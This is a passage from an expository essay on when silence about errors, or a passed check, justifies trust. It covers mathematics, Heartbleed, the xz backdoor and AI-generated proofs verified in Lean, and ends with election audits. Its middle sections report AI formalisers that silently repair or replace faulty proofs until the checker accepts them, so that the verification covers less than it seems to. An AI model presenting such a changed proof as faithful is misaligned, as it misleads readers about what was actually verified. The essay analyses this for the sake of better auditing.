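Take 1,000 public functions, 200 of them wrong, so that e is 20%. If q is 50%, people will have reported 100 of the wrong ones. That leaves 900 functions with no reported fault, of which 800 are correct, so a function that nobody has complained about has an 89% chance of being right. In general, a share 1 − e of outputs is correct and draws no complaint. An output has a reported fault only if it is wrong and someone has exposed it, which happens with probability e × q, so the share with no complaint is 1 − e × q. Dividing one by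 the other gives

Chance of being correct, given silence = (1 − e)/(1 − e × q)

| Coverage, q | Wrong functions among those with no complaint | Chance that one of these is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 of 1,000 | 80% |
| 50% | 100 of 900 | 89% |
| 95% | 10 of 810 | 99% |

The absence of error reports multiplies the odds of an error by 1 − q. When q is zero, it provides no evidence of correctness, even if the function has been public for ten years. It provides strong evidence only when q is high. A q of 50% only halves the odds of an error, while a q of 95% divides them by twenty.

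Coverage, like the protection from a check, is the product of several chances. Suppose there is a 25% chance that anyone has examined how the function treats late invoices, a 60% chance that this person would notice the missing grace period, and a 40% chance that they would report it where the second developer would see it. Then q is 6%, and a year without complaints raises the chance that her function is correct from 80% to 81%.

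A random audit that finds no errors is stronger evidence of correctness than an absence of reported errors, because the audit's sample size is known. Someone who relies on the absence of reports rarely knows how many people checked, or whether anyone did.

### Errors that stood for years in mathematics

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medal winner, came to distrust the absence of reported errors in published mathematics after finding serious mistakes in his own papers. Mathematics ought to be a favourable case for catching errors, because the arguments are public, the readers are experts and many of them need the results for their own work. *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014), a set of lecture slides, describes how long his mistakes lasted.

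Vladimir Voevodsky wrote a paper in 1992–93 that helped lay the groundwork for motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, and none of them noticed an error. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky lectured on the subject while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake and that the lemma couldn't be saved as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

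For more than five years, then, a reader would have seemed to have excellent grounds for treating the lack of reported errors as evidence that the paper was correct. Goldberg's first condition held, and there had been plenty of time. The second condition was probably the weak point, because people could study and use the paper without checking each step. Voevodsky's explanation was that people "hardly ever" check an argument in detail if it is technical, hard to check and similar to arguments known to be correct, and its author is trusted. AI-written proofs and programs often fit most of this description, and people may trust a model because they have seen it succeed before.

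The absence of reported errors misled readers more about the paper's proof than about its applications. Reusing a theorem can reveal that it is false, but people can miss a false step in its proof if the consequences they draw from the theorem are true.

Another of Voevodsky's errors went uncorrected even after someone reported it. In 1989 he and Michael Kapranov published a paper relating two kinds of mathematical object. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson released an argument implying that the paper's main result was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky remained sure of this until the autumn of 2013. Simpson claimed to have a counterexample but couldn't identify the faulty step in the paper, so nobody knew whether the mistake was in the paper or in Simpson's argument. Other researchers stopped using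 the result, but none of them openly challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov, who by then had strong reputations. Many specialists had doubts, but a newcomer looking for a published correction would have found none.

Mathematicians can also find errors quickly. Andrei Suslin found a mistake in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch soon after its publication, although the new proof, which replaced one paragraph with thirty pages, wasn't public until 1993. Cases like these show that q can be low for a particular lemma in a well-read paper, but they don't give a figure for q in mathematics, because they include only the errors that somebody eventually found.

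Low coverage matters more when results build on one another. Quanta Magazine (2015) quotes Voevodsky's warning about "an accumulation of mistakes", since a flaw in one proof affects every proof that relies on it. If a theorem rests on twenty earlier results and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is about 82%. To guard against such errors, Voevodsky wrote his proofs in a proof assistant.

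### Many eyes and Heartbleed

Open-source programmers have a well-known version of the argument from silence. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1999) named it Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and stated it as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." More fully, he claimed that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly characterise almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds objected to an earlier version because the person who finds a problem often isn't the one who understands it, and he thought finding it was the bigger challenge.

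Raymond's explanation works well for bugs that users notice. Each user runs a program differently, so more users try out more of the situations in which it can fail. If they can also read the source code, they can report which line looks wrong instead of just saying that the program crashed. But this process starts with a symptom, so it does little to reveal a fault that causes ordinary users no trouble, such as a security hole that nobody has yet attacked. A program can run for years without crashing and still let an intruder in, which weakens Raymond's argument that a system as complex as Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs if the law were false.

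The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL was of this kind. To confirm that a connection was alive, one computer could send another a short message and state its length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords. Honest users saw nothing unusual because they stated the right length.

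In 2011, a volunteer wrote the faulty OpenSSL code behind the Heartbleed bug. A single reviewer approved it, and it was released in March 2012. Schneier, in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, writes that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free but none took the time to review the code after its release. Neel Mehta of Google reported the bug on 1 April 2014, just over two years after the release. According to Troy Hunt, a security specialist, about 17% of the world's secure websites were said to be vulnerable at that point.

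Very few people read OpenSSL's code, although a huge number used it. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* reported that the project had eleven developers, most of them volunteers, and a supporting foundation with one full-time employee and $2,000 in donations the year before. Companies paid for new features, but Steve Marquess of the foundation told CNN that no money went to reviewing or auditing the code. He also told Communications of the ACM that the saying about many eyes is valid, but that visible code doesn't help if no one has the time or motivation to look at it.

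Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source is Safer* notes that Raymond's claim survives, strictly speaking, because it only applies when there are enough eyes. This defence makes the claim nearly useless to someone deciding whether to trust a program. If every late discovery only proves that too few people had looked, she has to know how many people have looked before she can apply the claim, and she can't learn that from the number of users.

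The Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed independently at about the same time as Google. This suggests the bug wasn't especially hard to find for skilled people who looked in the right place. If so, the bug had gone unreported mainly because so few had looked, though one coincidence is weak evidence.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was testing database software when he noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use, and found a backdoor that would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected machines. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. The backdoor had been out for about five weeks and reached test versions of several Linux systems,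 but hardly any of the stable versions that most people run.

Unlike Heartbleed's author, this contributor was trying to keep readers from noticing the harmful code. Much of it sat in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packages for download but not in the public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed it. Readers are less likely to find an error that someone has deliberately hidden than an honest mistake in the same place, so the absence of reported errors is weaker evidence against sabotage.

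Openness still made the late discovery possible. Freund didn't need the project's permission or help to trace slow logins to the responsible files. With a closed product, he might only have been able to report the slow logins, and the vendor might have ignored a half-second delay. His discovery closely fits Raymond's account, since he strained the program in an unusual way, saw a symptom and could read the source. But the discovery also depended on the attacker's code being slow enough for someone to notice.

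Freund's check protected people who received xz in a stable version, even though they never ran one themselves. The ability to check OpenSSL's code did not protect its users' data in 2012 and 2013, and openness helped them only from April 2014.

### More output than readers

AI systems can lower coverage just by producing more. Suppose that volunteers carefully examine 10,000 public programs a year and report 80% of the errors in them. If people publish 20,000 programs a year, an error in a randomly chosen program has a 40% chance of being reported that year. If AI agents raise the number to 200,000 and the volunteers do no more than before, the chance falls to 4%. With e at 20%, the probability that a program is correct after a year without reported errors falls from 87% to less than 81%. Someone whose expectations are based on the earlier 20,000 programs will put too much trust in the absence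 of reports.

New versions cause a similar problem. If an agent rewrites a library every month, ten years of use without complaints are evidence about code that mostly no longer exists. A memo that a chatbot writes for one person has no other readers who might object, and that person may rely on it only a minute after it is written.

### AI systems that search for errors

AI systems also find errors, some of them in code that people had trusted for decades. In January 2026 OpenSSL's developers fixed twelve vulnerabilities, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them. At least one dated from the 1990s, so it had gone unfixed despite the extra attention OpenSSL received after Heartbleed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The model also found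 a 16-year-old bug in the video library FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing the bug.

Both companies were describing their own products, and they had more reason to announce old bugs than searches that found nothing. But the bugs had been there all along, so a long absence of reported errors in famous, heavily used code was weaker evidence of correctness than many people assumed. The bugs that people found in Lean's kernel with AI help in the summer of 2026 suggest the same about a small program that experts had inspected closely. These finds don't show how many bugs remain undiscovered, so they can't show how much weaker the evidence was.

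A lack of reported errors could become better evidence of correctness if people ran such searches on most public code, but how much better would depend on how thorough each search was. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan had OpenAI's o3 look 100 times for a bug he already knew about in part of Linux's file-sharing code. It found the bug in eight runs. If each run has an 8% chance of finding an error when there is one, one clean run would raise the probability that a program is correct from 80% to about 81%. If the runs were independent, 28 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding the error. Current models are much stronger than o3, so their success rates can't be inferred from its 8%, but one clean report is still hard to interpret when the search's success rate is unknown.

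Repeating the search also doesn't help with errors that the searching model can't recognise, which are a particular risk when the same model wrote the code. Suppose that 20% of functions are wrong, and that in a quarter of these the model repeats the mistake it made in writing the code when it reads it. If it finds 95% of the other errors, a function with no reported fault has a 93% chance of being correct. Even if it found all the others, the figure would rise only to 94%. A different model, or a person who knows the contracts, could find more of the remaining errors than another thousand runs of the same model.

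The absence of reported errors also depends on what people do with the errors they find. Heelan's runs produced 28 false reports alongside the eight true ones. If developers receive many false reports, they may stop reading reports carefully and leave a true one unanswered. When an AI system can produce a hundred suspected problems overnight, working out which ones are real may take more effort than finding them, though Torvalds considered finding a problem the bigger challenge. Researchers who confirm a security bug usually keep it private until the developers have a fix, so even a well-searched program can have known bugs that its users haven't heard about. Criminals and intelligence agencies have reason to keep the bugs they find secret for much longer, and AI tools help them search too.

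A project could give its users better evidence than an absence of reported errors by publishing a record of its searches for faults, including the version, tool and parts of the code each one covered. It could also test a search by planting faults in the code and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 16 of 20, it catches about 80% of faults of that kind, and a clean result would raise the chance that a function is correct from 80% to about 95%. The second developer could then base her decision on an actual search instead of guessing how much a year without complaints should count.

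## Does a passed check cover the claim? AI-generated mathematics in 2026

People can also misjudge a check that passed. The invoice function would pass all its tests and still overcharge customers, because no test covers the ten days' grace. Mathematicians had the same problem in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems produced results too long or too numerous for anyone to read. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October and claimed a result in Yang–Mills theory on 26 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Readers have good reason to believe some of these theorems, but much less reason to trust the written arguments that came with them.

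### 722 manuscripts, partly formalised

OpenAI's manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some of the unformalised results could be faulty. Lean proofs came with 162 manuscripts, about 22% of the total. This share is presumably smaller because one result can take up several manuscripts.

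OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits unnamed experts with finding the error, while Mint writes that OpenAI identified it. Both could be right if a reader reported the error and the company confirmed it.

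None of these accounts mentions whether the withdrawn results had Lean proofs. They probably didn't, because a sign error in the text would not have invalidated a Lean proof of the same theorem. With such a proof, OpenAI could have corrected the text and kept the result.

Mint also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Correcting a hypothesis matters more than correcting a citation because it changes the theorem, so anyone who used the earlier version may have relied on a false statement.

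The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of the 722, or 2.4%. That is a lower limit on the share with errors, because most of the other 705 have probably not had a careful reader. The mathematicians cited by Infobae expect it could take months or years to understand all the material. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

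Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI says there are thousands. Publishing them would help readers judge how often the model succeeds, but not how often a manuscript is wrong.

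### Faithful to the statement, faithful to the argument

Even for the formalised results, readers need to know what Lean checked. Eigner and colleagues call a formalisation statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim with the same objects, conditions and conclusion, including every number. It is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. A statement-faithful proof is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but checking whether the published derivation is right requires an argument-faithful one.

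Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show with a school-level example how a formalisation can be faithful to the statement but not to the argument. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof and asked for a Lean version. The proof contained two false claims, that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

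The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The proof works because a square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1. So the theorem is true and Lean's result is sound, but a reader who thought the result also covered the original text would believe a false factorisation.

In another test, Bastounis and colleagues supplied a correct proof about symmetric matrices, and the model replaced it with a shorter one. They attribute both results to how AI systems formalise proofs. The system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, but Lean checks only whether the translation proves the formal theorem. The system can therefore succeed by translating the original argument, repairing it or replacing it, and if the original argument is wrong, a faithful translation can't succeed.

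### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth. OpenAI announced a flow that doesn't, because its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI described the 616,000 lines of Lean that came with its 166-page paper as formalisations of the paper's results.

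Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation Nφ = F. Here F is a known function on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined), N takes the derivative in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The lemma limits how large φ can be, given how large F is:

Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

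Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The symbol ‖F‖ₘ stands for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K don't depend on F. To control two derivatives of φ, the paper's version needs bounds on six derivatives of F, while the Lean version needs bounds on seven. Because it needs more information about F, the Lean version is weaker and doesn't prove the lemma as OpenAI wrote it.

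The two bounds differ because they come from different proofs. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k, and add up their contributions to φ. Solving the equation can multiply a wave's contribution by about |k|, and each extra controlled derivative of F divides it by about |k|. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink like 1/|k|³, but the Lean proof adds up terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires a fifth derivative.

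The sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite for any power above 2, so the paper's shorter argument looks right, provided its earlier limit on the factor |k| holds. A person has to verify this because Lean never checked that argument. The main theorem doesn't depend on the sharper bound, since Lean accepted a proof that doesn't use it.

The other difference that Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail is larger. It concerns a bound on the pressure that OpenAI uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how far apart the solutions are. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply their difference varies from place to place, and the argument for it is substantially different. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

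Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages, and each time it described the mismatch after about three minutes. They had told the model which passage they suspected, so its agreement adds little to their case. The evidence is in the formulas and the code, which anyone can compare, though doing so by hand took them a great deal of time. Two mismatches don't show how much of the 166 pages lacks a counterpart in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues expect there are more, and after a preliminary look they think substantial mismatches are very likely in a companion proof about Euler's equations, which describe fluids without friction.

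They write that readers can learn from the Lean code that the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct, and they take no position on whether the paper's proof is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked one, and human readers still have to check the other. Nearly two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the paper's proof.

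### A limit on translators

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can produce faithful translations in every case. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that

(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. The equation x + y = n, for example, always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r doesn't exist either.

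Lean can still accept a translation. Its library has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1. The formula then becomes 4 = 4, so Lean has checked a true statement about a number that the textbook never defined.

The theorem is that no program can determine, for every equation of this kind with nine or more unknowns, whether n exists. Even a program that could determine whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary program can do, would sometimes fail. So no translator can detect every definition that refers to nothing and should therefore be refused.

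The theorem covers an endless family of equations, many far harder than x + y = n, so it doesn't imply that a particular translation is beyond checking. A careful translator could also write the existence of n into the Lean theorem as an explicit condition, so that readers would see what remained to be proved. The result would then be conditional, unlike the textbook's remark, but readers could tell the two apart.

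Eigner and colleagues conclude from this theorem that a person must stay involved. That doesn't quite follow, because nothing in the theorem suggests that people do better than programs on the hard equations. Their example of the largest value of x·e^(−x) gives a stronger reason, since only the author knew whether 0.37 meant an exact or a rounded number.

What has happened in practice is better evidence of the danger than the theorem is. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta claimed in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book had formal versions, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a formal version without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that what the system had proved in algebraic geometry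 was exactly what Mathlib already contained.

These comments come from a discussion thread and concern only some of the books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. But Lean had accepted the code, and Meta had also checked whether the translations kept the original meaning, mostly by using other AI systems.

### The Riemann hypothesis without a paper

Alpöge published no written proof, so his release can't have a mismatch between proof and Lean code of the Navier–Stokes kind. The code fills 175,187 files and came with a four-page statement. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* reports that in the statement he acknowledged a limited command of some of the mathematics and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He had mentioned a 250,000-page proof, but later called that a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying, "The Lean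 is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

So belief in the result rests on the people who have rerun the check, because it can't rest on the author's understanding. The organisation that develops Lean reran it within a day and issued a joint statement with the Mathlib Initiative. By then dozens of people had recompiled the code without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* adds that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo.

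Sutherland published the most detailed record. He compiled every file and then ran the proof through checkers that other people had written independently of Lean's kernel. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the results:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| nanoda | accepted the proof in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | accepted the proof in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

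These extra runs are useful because the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda that summer, and a false proof is less likely to pass four checkers than two. Lean runs a public site where anyone can submit a rival kernel, because disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, but in this case the kernels agreed.

The kernels can't check whether the theorem they accepted is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding a formal version of this statement to Mathlib. They did so more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so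 nobody could have worded it to suit his proof.

Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classic result about prime numbers. This is some evidence that the definitions are right, since badly wrong ones would probably have made the proof impossible.

Somebody still had to confirm that Alpöge proved this version and not a similar one. A participant on Lean Zulip recommends stating the target theorem in a challenge file that imports nothing outside Mathlib. A program called Comparator can then check a submitted proof against that file and detect a changed statement or an extra assumption.

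Two comparison tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland confirmed the match and checked the assumptions. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the hypothesis. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which could have revealed a formal statement that was too weak.

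Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but the checks cover less than that name might suggest. People use it for more than one conjecture. As unwire.hk explains, the verified theorem covers Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider conjectures about other L-functions. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think those had been proved too.

Mathematicians now want an explanation of Alpöge's proof that they can read, and Rubinstein has published a draft of one. Bastounis and colleagues questioned whether the text and the Lean code matched in the Navier–Stokes paper. They point out that translating a Lean proof back into ordinary language raises the same problem, because someone has to check that the new text matches the code. An explanation of Alpöge's proof could contain a false step even though the Lean code has none.

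In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, and that a proof that passes its check will very probably satisfy him. But he doesn't yet understand why the hypothesis is true, and says he has to do the work to understand it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't mean the institute has found a fault.

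### A proof that outsiders can't read

Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the forces between elementary particles. The prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent piece of mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle can't have zero mass. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI claims to have proved existence and has said little else. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. On the same day, OpenAI published its model's output on two other problems, the Kakeya conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis.

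The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. That is a sensible precaution after the three withdrawals. If the members endorse the proof, outsiders will have expert testimony to rely on, but they may still not know how much each member has read. If the five divided the pages equally, each would read about 230 and nobody would have followed the whole argument.

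Until the committee reports, readers have only OpenAI's word. The company's record gives them some reason to trust it, since Lean accepted its Navier–Stokes proof. But its confidence in unformalised proofs has been less reliable. It had to retract its endorsement of one of six proofs in First Proof's first round, and it withdrew the three manuscripts a day after publishing them.

Withholding the text also removes the small protection that comes from being able to check a proof, even if nobody does. Anyone who doubts the Navier–Stokes paper can look for a mistake in it, as Hansen's team did with two of its inequalities. Nobody outside the committee's circle can do that with the Yang–Mills proof, so the lack of reported errors is not evidence that the proof is correct.

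### Believing the theorem and believing the text

The table shows what the four releases justify so far. It separates the manuscripts with Lean proofs from the rest because readers have quite different grounds for believing the two groups.

| Release | What people or programs have checked | The theorem | The written argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts with Lean proofs | Lean accepted a proof of the main result | Probably true, if the formal statement is faithful | Uncertain until someone reads it |
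| Manuscripts without Lean proofs | No independent check of most of them | Plausible at best | Uncertain, and three have already failed |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean accepted a proof, and specialists compared parts of it with the paper | Very probably true | Uncertain, and different from the Lean proof in places |
| Riemann hypothesis | Four checkers accepted the proof, and several people examined the statement | Almost certainly true | None from the author, and only a draft explanation |
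| Yang–Mills | A committee has the text | Supported only by OpenAI's word | Impossible for outsiders to judge |

The manuscripts with Lean proofs rank below the Riemann hypothesis because their formal statements are newer and have had fewer readers. About 156 of the 372 main results have formalisations. If 2% of those formal statements differed in some important way from the claims in the manuscripts, about three of the claimed theorems would lack a proof, even if Lean checked every proof correctly. Running more kernels wouldn't reveal them. Someone would have to read the formal statements and the definitions they use.

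For many purposes, the theorem is enough. A number theorist who has proved a result assuming the Riemann hypothesis can now drop the assumption, even though nobody can read the proof of the hypothesis. Someone who only wants to know whether fluid equations can break down doesn't need a readable proof either.

Other uses of a paper depend on its text. Mathematicians often borrow a lemma or a technique without using the main theorem. Someone who needs Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper can rely on the bound Lean verified, with m + 5 derivatives, but would have to check the paper's bound with m + 4 herself. If she assumed that Lean had verified the whole paper, she would use the m + 4 bound without checking it.

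The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians issued in June 2026, describes proofs as valuable for both the certainty and the understanding they provide. The Navier–Stokes paper offers an explanation, but nobody has established that every step is true. Bastounis and colleagues think it would be worse if mathematicians accepted a wrong written proof because a different proof passed in Lean. Those mathematicians would then misunderstand why a true theorem is true, and future AI systems might learn the mistake from the published text.

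### Auditing whether a check addressed the claim

Eigner and colleagues propose a routine audit for finding such mismatches, in statistics and simulation as well as mathematics. A person first states the claims, and nobody may change the list once the tools start running. Each tool then works from the original wording, because copying another tool's code would copy its misreadings too. The auditor may be an AI system. It sees the claims, the source and the finished artefacts, but not the reasoning of the system that produced them. Its main tasks are these:

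1. It extracts the claims from the source again and records which artefact checks each one.
2. It looks for verdicts that are correct but cover less than they seem to, such as a Lean proof that uses extra axioms or a default value for an empty set.
3. It translates each artefact literally back into a sentence and compares the sentence with the claim.
4. It changes one condition or number at a time and runs the check again. If the check still passes after a change that ought to matter, it never used that item.
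5. It logs every mismatch and proposes one of five verdicts for each claim.

The next table lists the verdicts. The examples apply them to cases described above and don't come from an actual audit.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference from the claim | Alpöge's theorem, compared with Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The cubic polynomial |
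| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | Lemma 8.6, with m + 5 in place of m + 4 |
| Undecided | Nobody can yet tell whether the artefact matches | "The largest value is 0.37", until the author explains it |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A faithful translation of the argument with the sign error |

If more than one verdict applies, the audit reports the worst. Eigner and colleagues rank a changed statement as the worst verdict, because readers would mistake it for an answer to the author's question. If the statement has changed, or a report of success would be false, the audit stops until a person decides whether to ask for another attempt, accept the mismatch and label it, change the claim openly, or give up on it.

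A small trial shows how translating back can help. Lean proved one of the claims, that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. MATLAB, a program for numerical and symbolic calculation, couldn't prove it directly, so the AI agent wrote n as 6k + r and had MATLAB check the six possible remainders, r = 0 to 5. The literal translation showed that MATLAB had checked only those six cases. The agent had made the step from six remainders to all natural numbers in a comment. That step is easy here, but in a harder problem it could contain the mistake.

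The audit has serious limits, most of which Eigner and colleagues acknowledge. In their version, one AI system writes the artefacts for every tool, translates them back and does the audit. If it misreads one claim in twenty and repeats each misreading for all three tools, the three results will agree, but one claim in twenty will still be wrong. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating part of the audit with a different model or a human reviewer.

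The literal translations can be unfaithful too. A person has the final say, but she can't read every artefact when there are hundreds of results. The records point her to claims where the tools disagreed or the wording was ambiguous. If every tool got a claim wrong in the same way, the records would show no problem, and only someone who knew what the author meant would notice the error.

Eigner and colleagues also haven't tested whether the audit works. Their trial covered two claims and ended before the audit began. They haven't measured how many mismatches it finds, how much time it takes, or whether it does better than a careful reader with no special procedure.

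Some of its steps are still useful, because they take little work and don't depend on a proof assistant. The company in the billing example could list every term in its contracts next to the test that covers it, and would see that no test covers the ten days' grace.

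## What courts, elections and regulators require

Election specialists, courts and AI regulators have all had to decide whether it is enough that something can be checked, or whether someone must check it. Election specialists have worked out in the most detail what a check must establish and how much checking that takes. Courts hold whoever signs a document responsible for checking it. The European Union will require some AI systems to keep records that people can inspect, and has separate rules on who must monitor those systems in use.

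### Voting machines and paper ballots

A paperless voting machine stores votes only in its own memory. If a software fault moves 500 votes from one candidate to another, nobody can later find out what the voters chose. Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a requirement that rules out such machines. They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected software error can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A scanner that counts paper ballots can meet this requirement even if its software is full of mistakes, because people can count the paper by hand.

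Software independence is a form of checkability, so a county can satisfy the definition even if it locks its ballots in a warehouse and never opens the boxes. Stark and Wagner (2012), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, therefore argue that an election should produce convincing evidence that the reported outcome reflects how people voted. They combine software-independent systems with a compliance audit, which checks whether the paper record is complete and intact, and a risk-limiting audit, which compares the reported outcome with the paper. Appel and Stark (2020) likewise say that officials need an auditable voting system and must then audit the results.

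### How a risk-limiting audit works

In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. Before starting, they set a risk limit, which is the largest chance they will accept of the audit confirming a wrong winner.

Suppose 100,000 people voted, the scanners report 60% for Alice and 40% for Bob, and the risk limit is 5%. One standard method compares the reported result with a tie. The officials start with a score of 1. A ballot for Alice is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely under the reported result as in a tie, so each one multiplies the score by 1.2. A ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The officials can stop once the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the first 150 ballots include 90 for Alice and 60 for Bob, the score is

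1.2^90 × 0.8^60 ≈ 20.5

and the audit is over. With 89 for Alice and 61 for Bob, the score would be only 13.7, and the officials would draw more ballots.

The limit of 20 keeps the risk to 5% because the score's average would stay at 1 if the election were really a tie, with half the ballots raising it by a fifth and half lowering it by a fifth. If the score reached 20 in more than one tie out of twenty, its average would have to be higher than 1. If Bob had won, a score of 20 would be even less likely. So when the reported winner is wrong, there is at least a 95% chance that officials count every ballot by hand and correct the result.

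When the reported result is right, the number of ballots they need depends mainly on how close the contest was.

| Reported share for the winner | Ballots needed on average |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 600 |
| 51% | about 15,000 |

The audit therefore takes the most work when a small error could change the winner. In the first case, officials look at about 0.15% of the ballots, yet they would very probably correct a wrong outcome. Few companies could protect their customers by checking so small a share of their work, because an election audit only has to protect one overall result. A company that audited 150 invoices might learn that its billing was mostly right, but a customer whose incorrect invoice wasn't in the sample would still pay the wrong amount.

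The audit also has to come before anyone acts on the result. According to Free Speech For People (2025), a campaign group that examined the 2024 audits in seven swing states, Michigan certifies its elections from computer totals and audits the paper ballots months later. An audit that late can reveal an error, but the wrong candidate may already be in office.

### Ballots that voters don't read

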